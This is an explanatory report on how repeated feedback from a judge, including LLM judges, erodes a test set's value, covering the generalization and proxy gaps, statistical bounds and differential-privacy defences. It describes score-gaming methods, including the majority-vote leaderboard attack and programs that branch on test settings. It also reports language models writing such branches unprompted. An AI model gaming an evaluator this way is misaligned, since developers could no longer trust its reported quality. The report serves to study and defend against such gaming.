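# How repeated feedback from an evaluator erodes its value as an independent check

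## What makes a judge an independent check

Developers of AI systems often improve a piece of work in a loop. A model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the model revises it in response, until the score stops rising or the budget runs out. Developers then treat the last score as evidence that the result is good. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the earlier scores shaped the work, which the last score does not show.

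In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a loop of this kind for designing web pages. One Claude agent built a page from a short prompt. Another opened the page in a browser, clicked through it, scored it on four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and wrote a critique, which went back to the first agent. A run took 5 to 15 iterations and up to four hours. Scores rose and then levelled off. The engineer who built the loop found the later pages better on the whole, but regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The page with the highest score was therefore not always the best, though this judgment rests on one person's taste and has no numbers to support it.

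The *generator* is whatever produces and revises the work, such as a model, an agent, a search program, or a team of researchers tuning a classifier by hand. The *judge* is whatever scores the work, such as a test set with an answer key, a person, a reward model (a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer), or a language model with a rubric. In each *round*, the generator submits work, receives feedback, and may revise. Usually the work is a whole system, such as a program or a prompt, and the judge scores it on a fixed list of test items called the *reused set*. Statisticians call such a set a *holdout* when the generator cannot see the items. A *fresh set* contains items from the same source that were not used for any earlier feedback. The *transcript* is the full record of feedback the generator has received, and a choice is *adaptive* if the generator used the transcript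 in making it.

Language models are now commonly used as judges. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an LLM judge as a function, implemented by a large language model, that returns a score, label, ranking or written rationale for the samples it receives. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) credits the practice to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues and attributes its appeal to cost and scale, because human evaluators are slow and expensive.

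The statistical side of the problem is older and has its own field, adaptive data analysis. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues founded it with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), which first circulated in 2014. They asked how many questions an analyst can answer accurately from a single sample when each question may depend on earlier answers.

### Scores on work fixed in advance

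Suppose a developer finishes a system, locks it, and only then draws 1,000 pass/fail items at random. The system's score is an average of 1,000 independent results, and each result has the same expected value: the pass rate the system would have on fresh items in general. Averages of many independent results rarely stray far from their expected value. Hoeffding's inequality says how rarely. For a system $f$ and a reused set $S$ of $n$ items, each scored between 0 and 1,

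$$\Pr\big(|\hat J_S(f) - J(f)| > \tau\big) \le 2e^{-2\tau^2 n},$$

where $\hat J_S(f)$ is the average score on $S$, $J(f)$ is the average the same judge would give over all fresh items, and $\tau$ is the size of the error. Set the right-hand side to 0.05 and $n$ to 1,000, and $\tau$ comes out at 0.043. With 95% confidence, then, the score is within about 4.3 points of the truth about fresh items.

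The inequality holds for any system and any judge, so its bound is somewhat loose. At 10,000 items it allows an error of 1.4 points, whereas *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses an exact interval to put the error for pass/fail scoring at no more than about 1 point.

What if there are many candidates? The union bound covers this case: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For $k$ candidates the chance that any score is off by more than $\tau$ is therefore at most $2ke^{-2\tau^2 n}$. Solving for the error, with $\delta$ as the tolerated chance of failure, gives

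$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 points for one candidate and 6.4 for 100. It rises only to 8.0 for 10,000 candidates, because it depends on the logarithm of $k$, the number of candidates. The margin holds for every candidate at once, so a developer can publish only the best of the hundred and still have a bound on the error in its score. A test set of modest size can therefore compare an enormous number of systems, provided the whole list existed before anyone saw a score.

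### The step that fails

Hoeffding's inequality requires $f$ to be independent of $S$. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that a team makes its model depend on the holdout when it modifies the model because of an earlier holdout score. From then on, the 1,000 results are no longer independent draws centred on $J(f)$, since the team arrived at $f$ partly through changes that happened to look good on the items in $S$. The inequality then gives no bound at all, because its premise is false.

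Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, set this out formally. They treat an analysis as a chain of steps $\mathcal A_1, \dots, \mathcal A_m$, where each step takes the data $S$ and the outputs of all earlier steps. The ordinary guarantee for step $i$ runs as follows: for every *fixed* list of earlier outputs $y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}$, the step gives an accurate result on most samples $S$. In a feedback loop, however, the earlier outputs are not fixed. Each is $Y_j = \mathcal A_j(S, Y_1, \dots, Y_{j-1})$, a function of the very sample that will test the next step. For any given history most samples are harmless, but it does not follow that a sample is harmless for the history it produced itself. The union bound stumbles at the same place, because its list would have to include every candidate that could have arisen under every possible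 transcript. (Counting those transcripts is one way the theory arrives at its limits on rounds.)

A toy case shows how much repeated feedback can inflate a score. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, ten on each of a hundred topics. A generator answers each topic's questions by an arbitrary rule that does no better than a coin flip, so its pass rate on fresh questions is 50%. In each round, it tries a new arbitrary rule for one topic, receives its new total score, and keeps the change only if the total went up. Each round adds 0.88 correct answers on average. After a hundred rounds, one for each topic, the expected score is 58.8%, while the pass rate on fresh questions is still 50%.

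The error of 8.8 points is well above the 6.4-point margin that covers a hundred candidates fixed in advance, and by simple arithmetic the error exceeds 6.4 in more than nine runs out of ten. If the judge instead draws a thousand new questions every round, the same procedure makes no progress, because the luck that won one round does not carry over to the next.

The generator in this example needed only the total scores and never saw a question or an answer key. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, make the same point about benchmarks generally. Hiding the test set prevents contamination, where test items leak into training, but submissions can still come to depend on the test set through feedback. A generator that combines many random submissions by majority vote can raise its score even faster. Ordinary development tends to do less damage, and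 Allouah and Duchi describe the record of real benchmarks as more reassuring than the worst case.

### Three causes of an inflated score

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adaptation from two simpler problems that are easily confused with it. The paper analyzes self-improving agents, where the danger is a *false promotion*, in which the loop accepts a revision as an improvement although it is no better on fresh items. The paper's test loop ran for 200 rounds with up to eight candidate revisions in each, so all three problems had many chances to occur.

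One cause of inflated scores is selection within a round. If eight candidates would each pass 70% of fresh items, their scores on a 1,000-item test will vary with a standard error of about 1.4 points. If their errors are independent, the highest score will overstate that candidate's true rate by about 2 points on average. The effect is smaller for revisions of one system, which tend to succeed and fail on the same items. This inflation comes from luck and occurs even when no candidate has adapted to the test. Retesting the winner on a second fresh set would expose it.

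Repeated testing creates a separate problem, because the chance of a wrong approval grows with each test. A 5% chance of wrongly approving a useless revision is tolerable for a single test, but if 20 useless revisions are each tested on independent data, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 64%. Hardt illustrates the problem with a cartoon in which researchers test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one passes the significance threshold.

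Both of these problems would arise even if every round used fresh items, and standard corrections deal with them by counting the tests. Adaptive dependence comes from reusing items. Sun and colleagues write that later candidates "become functions of the evaluation set". Counting the tests actually run is then not enough, because a different sample would have led to different tests. A single adaptive step can cause this problem. In Freedman's paradox, which Hardt also describes, an analyst picks out the foods that correlate with blood pressure in a dataset and then fits a regression to those foods on the same data. The standard significance test can then show a convincing relationship where none exists.

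The yes/no test above contains all three. Each round picks the better of two versions, there are a hundred rounds, and each version carries over the luck of the ones before it. Only this carryover requires reusing the same set, and it makes many small errors add up to a large one.

### The generalization gap and the proxy gap

So far the question has been whether a judge's score on one set of items matches the score the same judge would give on others. A judge can pass that test perfectly and still be wrong. Write $Q(f)$ for the true quality of the work, on the same scale as the score. Then

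$$\underbrace{\hat J_S(f) - Q(f)}_{\text{reported score minus true quality}} = \underbrace{\hat J_S(f) - J(f)}_{\text{generalization gap}} + \underbrace{J(f) - Q(f)}_{\text{proxy gap}}.$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any judge and any generator. It is useful because the two terms have different causes and need different remedies.

In the yes/no test the answer key was correct, so the proxy gap was zero and the entire 8.8-point error was generalization gap. An LLM judge that favors long answers illustrates the reverse case. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* lists this verbosity bias among the known faults of such judges. Suppose the generator has learned to pad its answers, and the judge passes 80% of them on fresh prompts when careful readers would pass 65%. The proxy gap is 15 points. If the score on the reused set is 84%, the generalization gap adds another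 4, and the reported score overstates quality by 19 points. Testing on new prompts would remove the 4 points but not the 15, because adding more prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the judge's pass rate.

In most self-improvement loops, the judge that steers the training also supplies the evidence that training worked, according to *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). In the robot-manipulation loop studied there, a trained success classifier chose the episodes on which the robot's controller trained next. In one generation, it accepted 65 of 196 failed attempts, including some with misplaced objects that looked like successes. A flawed judge can inflate a system's score and also make the system itself worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that ended up worse than it began after revising its answers on feedback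 from a judge that had not seen the material the answers had to be consistent with.

Terms and definitions vary in the literature. Recht and colleagues use "adaptivity gap" for what this report calls the generalization gap, and reserve "generalization gap" for the sampling error of a new test set. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as true reward minus proxy reward, so an inflated score makes the gap negative there and positive here. Huang and colleagues split the gains between versions, rather than the scores as in the identity above, into "judge error" and a "transfer gap" that appears when conditions change, for example when a driving system moves to a new city. Here, a fresh set comes from the same source as the reused one, so a failure to transfer counts toward the proxy gap if true quality means quality under the new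 conditions.

Adaptive data analysis bounds only the generalization gap. Its theorems take a function that assigns each item a number between 0 and 1 and guarantee an estimate close to that function's average over the whole population of items. They don't guarantee that the function measures true quality. If a judge rewards padding, its population average includes that reward, and so will an accurate estimate of the average, even after thousands of adaptive rounds. A generator can therefore stay within every limit the theory sets on rounds while the proxy gap widens from the first revision onward.

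## How a generator can overfit a judge from its scores alone

In the yes/no test above, a generator gained 8.8 points in a hundred rounds by changing its answers one topic at a time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster method, an attack on machine-learning competitions that also uses only scores. Each participant submits a list of answers, and the organizer scores it against hidden labels and posts the result on a public leaderboard.

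### The majority-vote attack

Take a reused set of $n$ yes/no items. The generator proceeds as follows.

1. Flip coins to produce $k$ complete sets of answers.
2. Submit each set and note only whether it scored above half.
3. Leave the sets that scored above half as they are, and reverse every answer in the others.
4. For each item, choose the answer that most of the $k$ sets now give, and submit the result.

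Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low scorers in step 3. Reversing their answers lets us use them too, because a set of yes/no answers that is right on 48% of the items becomes right on 52%.

The gain follows from two short calculations. A random set of answers gets $n/2$ items right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt n/2$. Its average distance from $n/2$, in either direction, is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that standard deviation. Step 3 turns every miss into a gain of the same size, so each set is now right on an average share of

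$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

of the items. Coin flips treat all items alike, so this is also the chance that a given set is right on a given item.

Now look at a single item, on which $k$ independent sets vote. The number of correct votes exceeds $k/2$ by $k/\sqrt{2\pi n}$ on average, and its standard deviation is about $\sqrt k/2$. Dividing one by the other gives $\sqrt{2k/(\pi n)}$, so the majority is right with probability

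$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac12 + \frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac kn},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The approximation on the right is good while $k$ is well below $n$.

With 1,000 items, each reversed or retained set is right on about 51.3% of them. The majority vote is right on about 60% after 100 rounds and 69% after 400. (The simpler formula has begun to overshoot by 400 rounds, where it gives 70%.) To answer fresh items, the generator needs rules instead of lists of answers, for example programs that scramble the text of a question into a number and answer yes if the number is even. A majority vote among a hundred such programs is also an arbitrary rule, so its accuracy on fresh items stays at 50%.

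Blum and Hardt prove the growth rate $\sqrt{k/n}$ but not the constant. Their theorem covers any leaderboard whose reported scores are within $1/\sqrt n$ of the exact ones. Kaggle, the competition platform they studied, rounded scores to five decimal places, which meets that condition for tests of up to ten billion items. They also ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final submission's leaderboard score was strongly biased, but its error rate on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half.

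### What the scores give away

Each reply in this attack raises the generator's chance of being right on any item only from 50% to 51.3%, and it does not show which items were right. But every reply carries a little information about all 1,000 items, and the vote combines this information across replies. A hundred yes/no replies about whole submissions raise the generator's score to 60%, whereas it would score 55% if it were given the correct answers to 100 items and guessed the rest.

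The replies are informative because the cutoff is near the typical score. A random submission to a 1,000-item test scores 50%, give or take 1.6 points, so it is equally likely to land above or below half. If the judge had reported only whether a submission beat 60%, the answer would almost always have been no, and the generator would have had nothing to combine. Rules for releasing feedback can make use of this.

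The attack also involves very little adaptation. All $k$ random submissions could be written before the first score arrives, and only the final submission, which is built from their scores, depends on feedback. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) sorts queries into batches, starting a new batch only where queries depend on earlier answers. By this count the attack has two batches, however large $k$ is. The union bound covers the scores of all the random submissions, and only the final submission's score is off by more than the bound's margin.

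By the same formula, the generator needs about $\pi^2\tau^2 n$ rounds to raise its score by $\tau$ without improving. On 1,000 items, a false gain of 8 points takes about 65 rounds, whereas a margin of 8 points was enough to cover 10,000 candidates fixed in advance. Making the reused set ten times as large increases the number of rounds needed only tenfold.

### Inflating the score of a competent program

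A system that guesses at random is easy to spot in practice, but *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves a similar result for programs of any quality. The proof uses only one-bit feedback on which of two programs scored higher on the reused set.

The proof assumes that programs can sort test items into $m$ groups that are equally common in the population, and can behave differently on each group. More precisely, for any choice of which groups to treat well and which to treat badly, there is a program that scores $\sigma$ above some base level $\mu_0$ on the groups to treat well, $\sigma$ below it on the groups to treat badly, and exactly $\mu_0$ on the rest. Gallego calls this assumption richness.

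The generator pairs the groups off. For each pair it submits a program that does well on one group and badly on the other, and asks whether this program beats a reference program that scores $\mu_0$ everywhere. The reply reveals which of the two groups has more items in the reused set. After $m/2$ comparisons the generator writes a final program that does well on the larger group of every pair and badly on the smaller. In the population the two groups of a pair are equally common, so gains and losses cancel and the program's true average is exactly $\mu_0$. On the reused set its score is higher, on average by at least

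$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}},$$

provided $m$ is at most $n/4$. Since the number of comparisons is $k = m/2$, the inflation again grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

Inflation in Gallego's simulations was about $0.56\,\sigma\sqrt{m/n}$, more than four times what the theorem guarantees. With 48 items, six comparisons and the largest $\sigma$ the assumption permits, the theorem guarantees 3 points of inflation on a 100-point scale, and the simulation produced 14. At the simulated rate, 100 comparisons on 1,000 items would add about 12.5 points, somewhat more than the majority vote gains from as many replies. These results are for comparisons with a fixed reference, whereas an ordinary improvement loop compares each revision with the current best version. The difference disappears when the loop reports scores, because the generator can then make any comparison itself.

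The assumption often holds for software without any effort. A test harness typically passes a program its settings, such as the problem size, at run time, and the program can branch on them. In Gallego's experiments with GPU programs, language models wrote such branches although nobody had told them to game the test.

Gallego also proves a partial converse. Suppose programs can recognize only individual settings, at most $L$ of them, and no setting has a probability above $\mu_{\max}$. Then the average inflation is at most $2\sigma L\sqrt{\mu_{\max}/n}$. A cryptographic routine tested on one of a handful of standard moduli is vulnerable, because a few branches can cover them all. A routine tested on a problem size drawn from 100,000 possible values is much safer. This protection fails if programs can test whether a setting falls within a range, because a few ranges can divide even a very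 spread-out population into equal groups.

### The limit for every method of answering

Both attacks exploit a judge that reports or compares exact scores on the reused set. The judge could instead add noise to its scores, round them, or use different items for different rounds. These measures help, but only up to a limit that applies to all of them.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) studies statistical queries, which ask for the population average of a value assigned to each item. Scoring a submission is one such query. The judge holds $n$ random items and must answer each query to within a fixed error, even when the generator chooses queries based on earlier answers. The paper shows that no computationally efficient judge can do this for much more than $n^3$ adaptive queries. Later that year, *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and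 the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the figure to order $n^2$. An efficient judge therefore needs a reused set of order $\sqrt k$ items to answer $k$ adaptive queries accurately.

The proof uses an *interactive fingerprinting code*, a scheme for tracing pirated copies to the people who leaked them. For example, a company might stream a TV series to subscribers, some of whom pool their copies and put each episode online. To identify them, the company gives every subscriber a slightly different version with its own hidden marks. The pirates can mix their versions to make tracing harder, but wherever all their copies carry the same mark, the pirated episode carries it too. After each episode, the company compares the leaked marks with its records and cancels a subscription once the evidence against that subscriber is strong enough. It continues until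 the leaks stop. The code specifies how to choose the marks and read the evidence so that this works however the pirates mix their copies.

In the attack on a judge, the subscribers are all the items that could have been in the reused set, and the pirates are the $n$ items that are in it. Each query corresponds to an episode and assigns a mark of $+1$ or $-1$ to every possible item. The judge's answer corresponds to the pirated copy. Encryption keeps the judge from reading any marks except those on its own items. If all of these are $+1$, the judge has to answer close to $+1$, because the whole population might have that mark. Its answers therefore tend to follow the marks on its own items.

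The generator keeps a tally for every possible item, which rises when the judge's answer agrees with the item's mark and falls when it disagrees. For an item outside the reused set the tally drifts at random, and after $k$ queries it has wandered about $\sqrt k$ from zero. The items inside the set share a roughly constant amount of agreement per query, or about $1/n$ each, so their tallies climb to about $k/n$. The climb stands out from the drift once

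$$\frac kn > \sqrt k, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k > n^2.$$

The generator removes items from later queries as it identifies them, until the judge can read no marks and has to guess. Hardt and Ullman had used an older kind of code that is only guaranteed to expose one pirate at a time. They needed about $n^2$ queries for each of nearly $n$ items, hence their $n^3$ total.

These theorems assume that the generator designs the population and lacks only the list of items the judge drew. The number of possible items must also be far larger than the reused set, because otherwise the set would resemble the population and every query would be easy to answer. The encryption works only if the judge has limited computing power and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumptions. Steinke and Ullman do not need either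 assumption when each item is long enough, on the order of $n^2$ bits.

Steinke and Ullman's bound applies even if the judge only has to answer slightly more than half of the queries accurately, and even if an accurate answer can be off by as much as 0.99 on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. This is a weak requirement, since a judge that always answered 0 would never be off by more than 1.

The majority-vote attack defeats exact scores after a number of rounds proportional to $n$, far below the limit of order $n^2$. Careful methods of answering can last for more rounds than exact scores, up to that limit.

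### Later refinements of the bound

For a decade it was unclear how the required number of items depends on the permitted error $\alpha$. Steinke and Ullman's argument gives a minimum of order $\sqrt k/\alpha$, while the standard method of adding noise needs about $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$, which is 20 times as much at an error of 5 points. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, recount that Nissim and colleagues proved the higher figure necessary in 2018, but only for judges whose answers must also match the reused set. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) settled the question in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* with a method that needs about $\sqrt k/\alpha + 1/\alpha^2$ items, up to logarithmic factors. Answering even one query takes about $1/\alpha^2$ items, so Steinke and Ullman's lower bound was essentially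 right.

The judge also needs randomness to answer close to $n^2$ queries accurately against an opponent with unlimited computing power. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an opponent can make any deterministic judge fail within order $n\log n$ queries. The opponent simulates the judge on every reused set that is still possible, then picks a query for which any acceptable answer rules out a fixed fraction of those sets, so it soon identifies the real one. The result applies to any judge that rounds its scores by a fixed rule. An opponent with ordinary computing power is easier to resist, because the judge can extract a few random bits from its own items and expand them into noise that looks random to the opponent.

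The generator in these proofs holds the encryption keys for the whole population, but the limit of about $n^2$ remains even without this secret knowledge. Cohen and colleagues report that Nissim and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a model in which someone else chooses the population and the generator knows nothing about it that the judge does not. Favorable data can still allow more queries. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) aims for efficient methods in which the number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, under certain assumptions about the data distribution. Dependence between items lowers the limit. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that, under natural conditions, even a randomized judge can answer only order $n$ adaptive queries on correlated data.

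### Attackers and honest improvers

A generator that is trying to do good work will not encrypt its submissions or keep tallies on possible test items. The lower bounds of Hardt, Steinke and Ullman therefore describe what a judge cannot guarantee when nothing is known about the generator, but they are a poor forecast of what will happen in any particular development project.

The simpler attacks are closer to normal practice. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a "step-forward attack" on a leaderboard whose labels the researchers had shuffled so that no feature could predict them. The attacker submits a model for each feature and keeps the feature that produced the last jump in the posted score. It then tries adding each remaining feature to that one, and repeats the process. After ten features the model strongly overfitted the leaderboard, because every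 feature it had picked matched the shuffled labels by chance. This is ordinary stepwise model building, and a participant looking for useful features would have submitted the same models. The attack worked even against a leaderboard that posts a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far.

Blum and Hardt are more optimistic about typical behavior. They point out that analysts learn very little about the test set if they use it only to check whether their latest version scores well above the previous best, and they offer this as a reason overfitting is sometimes mild. Allouah and Duchi question whether this protection holds when a benchmark reports many criteria, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

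How much a generator selects on luck depends on how large the real improvements are. Suppose two versions of a system give different results on 100 of 1,000 items. Luck then moves the difference between their scores by about 1 point. A revision that is truly 3 points better will look worse only about once in a thousand times, so a generator choosing among such revisions mostly selects for real quality. A revision that changes nothing on average will look better nearly half the time. Once the real improvements have run out, whatever the generator's aim, keeping every revision with a higher score means selecting on luck alone.

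## How many rounds of feedback a test set can support

The attacks above show how few rounds of feedback are enough to inflate a score. The opposite question is how many rounds are safe, whatever the generator does with the replies. The union bound can help answer this if the replies are short. Although adaptive candidates are created only after feedback arrives, short replies make it possible to list in advance every candidate they could lead to.

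### Counting the possible transcripts

Suppose the judge answers each submission with $b$ bits, and everything else that affects the generator's choices, such as its training data and random numbers, is fixed. Then the generator has only one possible first submission. The second depends on the first reply, which has at most $2^b$ possible values, so there are at most $2^b$ possible second submissions. After $k$ rounds there are at most $2^{kb}$ possible transcripts, and each leads to one next submission. The full list of possible submissions is therefore fixed before the judge draws its items, and the items affect only which submissions on the list the generator makes.

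The union bound therefore applies to the list. Putting $2^{kb}$ candidates into the earlier formula shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the generalization gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{kb\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version of this in their paper on holdout reuse. If a bad outcome has probability at most $\beta$ under every fixed transcript, its probability in the adaptive process is at most $\beta$ times the number of possible transcripts. The bound holds for any distribution of items and any generator.

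Solving for the number of rounds at a tolerated gap of $\tau$ gives

$$k\le\frac{2n\tau^2-\ln(2/\delta)}{b\ln 2}.$$

At 95% confidence and a tolerance of 5 points, scoring a single system fixed in advance requires 738 test items. Each yes/no reply then requires 139 more. A score from 0 to 100 in whole points has 101 possible values, or 6.7 bits, and requires 923 more. The following table gives the number of rounds that test sets of different sizes can support.

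| Items in the reused set | Rounds with a one-bit reply | Rounds with a score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 30 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 66 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 716 | 107 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,208 | 1,082 |

With a test set of 1,000 items, the generator can receive one yes/no reply and revise its work before the final submission, and its final score is still guaranteed to be within 5 points of its true score on fresh items. Even one round of feedback in the form of a score from 0 to 100 removes that guarantee. Halving the tolerance to 2.5 points requires four times as many items for the same feedback.

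The number of rounds a test set can support depends on the form of the judge's feedback. If a generator submits eight candidates in every round, a separate yes/no reply for each uses 8 bits, so 10,000 items last for 8 rounds. Naming only the best of the eight uses 3 bits, so the same items last for 22 rounds. More precise scores also use more bits. The exact number of correct answers out of 10,000 has 10,001 possible values, and reporting it reduces the number of scores the judge can give from 10 to 5.

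Counting the possible replies more carefully can raise these numbers. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studies replies that reveal only whether a submission beat the best so far. If the judge stops after seven improvements, most strings of 50 replies are impossible. Only about 14 million different 50-reply transcripts can end with the seventh improvement, far fewer than $2^{50}$. With 5,000 items, this stopping rule guarantees a gap of at most 4.7 points, compared with 6.2 when all 50 bits are counted.

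Hoeffding's inequality can also give a wider margin than necessary, because it covers the worst case, a pass rate near 50%. Scores near 0 or 100% vary less from sample to sample. If every possible submission would pass at least 90% of fresh items on average, a sharper inequality allows 12 one-bit rounds on 1,000 items instead of 1. Bertran and colleagues use an inequality of this kind in their experiments, and it narrows their margins by up to about half.

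The same argument works if we count what comes out of the loop instead of what goes in. Suppose a generator receives unlimited feedback but must pass on its method in a short note, and a fresh copy of the generator, which has never seen the feedback, rebuilds the system from that note. The number of possible notes limits the rebuilt system's gap. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, notes of up to 32 tokens, and a test set of 5,000 items, the margin is nearly 20 points, mainly because the count includes every meaningless string of tokens.

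All of this assumes that the counted bits are the generator's only source of information about the items. Bertran and colleagues point out that a language model may have memorized test items during training, and the count would not include that information. Error messages, running times and any other output from a test run also have to be counted if they depend on the items.

### Comparing the guarantee with the attack

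With 10,000 items, the counting bound guarantees a gap of at most 5 points after 66 one-bit rounds. The majority-vote attack, which also uses one-bit replies, gains 5 points after about 247 rounds. The maximum number of one-bit rounds that 10,000 items can support while keeping the gap within 5 points for every possible generator must therefore be between 66 and about 247.

The comparison slightly overstates how many rounds the judge can support, because 247 is the point at which the attack's average gain reaches 5 points, while the bound allows only a 5% chance of a gap larger than that. About one attack in twenty gains more than 5 points after roughly 190 rounds, by a normal approximation. A better proof could therefore at most roughly triple the allowance of 66 rounds.

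For large test sets, the guaranteed number of one-bit rounds approaches $2.9\,n\tau^2$, while the attack needs $9.9\,n\tau^2$ rounds. Both grow in proportion to $n$ as long as the judge bases its yes/no replies on exact scores.

The bracket is much wider when the judge reports exact scores. On 10,000 items, the allowance is then only 5 rounds. The majority-vote attack can use the extra digits to weight each set of answers by how far its score was from half, which lets the generator gain 5 points after about 157 rounds instead of 247. The attack is only 1.6 times as fast, although each reply is 13 times as long. The length of a reply sets an upper limit on what the generator can learn from it, but for detailed replies this limit can be far higher than what the generator actually learns.

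### Measuring the information in feedback

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews research that directly measures the information revealed by earlier stages of an analysis. The central result of that research is that limiting this information also limits the bias of later stages.

The measure used by Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, is mutual information, which says how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an analyst could report any of $m$ results $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$, and chooses result number $T$. Each result has a true value $\mu_i$ and a random error whose spread is at most $\sigma$, in the sense that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

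$$\big|\mathbb E[\phi_T-\mu_T]\big|\le\sigma\sqrt{2I},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the choice $T$ and the results, in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

The proof starts from the fact that learning that the analyst chose result $i$ makes a lucky error in that result more likely. If this information changes the probabilities of the error by $D$ nats, it can move the average error by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. Averaging over the possible choices replaces $D$ with $I$ in the bound.

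This bound also applies to a single piece of writing, where there is no set of test items. Suppose a generator writes five equally good drafts, a judge scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, and the generator keeps the draft with the highest score. Each draft is equally likely to win, so the choice carries $\ln 5\approx1.61$ nats of information, and the winning score can be at most $\sqrt{2\times1.61}\approx1.79$ points too high on average. The actual average is about 1.16 points. For 100 drafts, the bound is 3.03 points and the actual average is 2.51. Russo and Zou note that the ratio of the two approaches 1 as the number of drafts grows.

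The inflation depends on how the generator chooses. If it picks at random between the two highest-scoring drafts, the average inflation falls to 0.83 points, because the choice depends less on luck. If one draft is far better than the others, it will score highest whatever the errors are, so there is almost no inflation. A draft that the generator chose before seeing any scores has none.

Scoring the winning draft again removes the 1.16 points if the judge's error is new each time. But if the draft scored highly because it contains a phrase that raises the judge's scores, the phrase will raise the second score too. The calculation leaves out this repeated error, which is part of the proxy gap.

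For a reused set, $\sigma$ is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and $k$ replies of $b$ bits carry at most $kb\ln2$ nats. The average gap is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{kb\ln2}{2n}}.$$

This is the counting bound without its confidence term. It allows 72 one-bit rounds on 10,000 items, close to the earlier 66, but 7 rounds on 1,000 items instead of 1. The limit in the table's first row is therefore so strict largely because it requires 95% confidence on a small set.

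Predictable replies use up less of the allowance. If the chance of a yes is at most 5% in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, each reply carries at most 0.29 bits of information, even though it is one bit long. The average bound then allows 251 rounds on a test set of 10,000 items.

Mutual information controls only the average, and Dwork and colleagues show that this can be a very weak guarantee for rare events. An outcome that would have a one-in-a-million chance if the analysis were independent of the data can have a one-in-four chance with 10 bits of mutual information. If there are only $2^{10}$ possible transcripts, the counting argument keeps the chance at or below about one in a thousand. The difference matters to a developer who runs a loop once and has to rely on the score it produces.

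### Differential privacy

Both bounds so far limit the total information in the feedback. A third approach limits what the feedback reveals about any *single item*. It comes from research on publishing statistics about people without exposing anyone's personal data.

If a hospital publishes the average blood pressure of its patients, someone who knows every patient's value but one can work out the missing value exactly. The hospital can prevent this by adding a little random noise to the average. If the noise is much larger than any one patient's effect on the average, the published number would have been almost equally likely with a different person in that patient's place.

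Differential privacy turns this into a definition. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta')$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one item and any set of outputs $E$,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(S')\in E]+\delta'.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much replacing one item can change the probability of any output. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the replacement makes any output at most about 10.5% more likely. The tiny term $\delta'$ allows for rare exceptions to this limit.

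In a feedback loop, the judge is the hospital and the test items are the patients. The definition suits loops for two reasons. First, any further processing of a private output is also private, provided it does not use the data again. If the judge's replies are private, so is everything the generator produces from them, however capable the generator is. Second, privacy degrades slowly over repeated use. Each of $k$ replies leaks a little about an item, but the leaks partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so the total grows roughly as $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$ while each leak is small.

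*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) credits Frank McSherry with a short argument that links privacy to overfitting. If one item in the reused set had been replaced by a fresh one, a private loop would have produced any given program with almost the same probability. The program it produces therefore cannot, on average, do much better on the item that was in the set than on the fresh one. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the average pass rates on the two differ by at most about 5 points, plus the tiny allowance $\delta'$.

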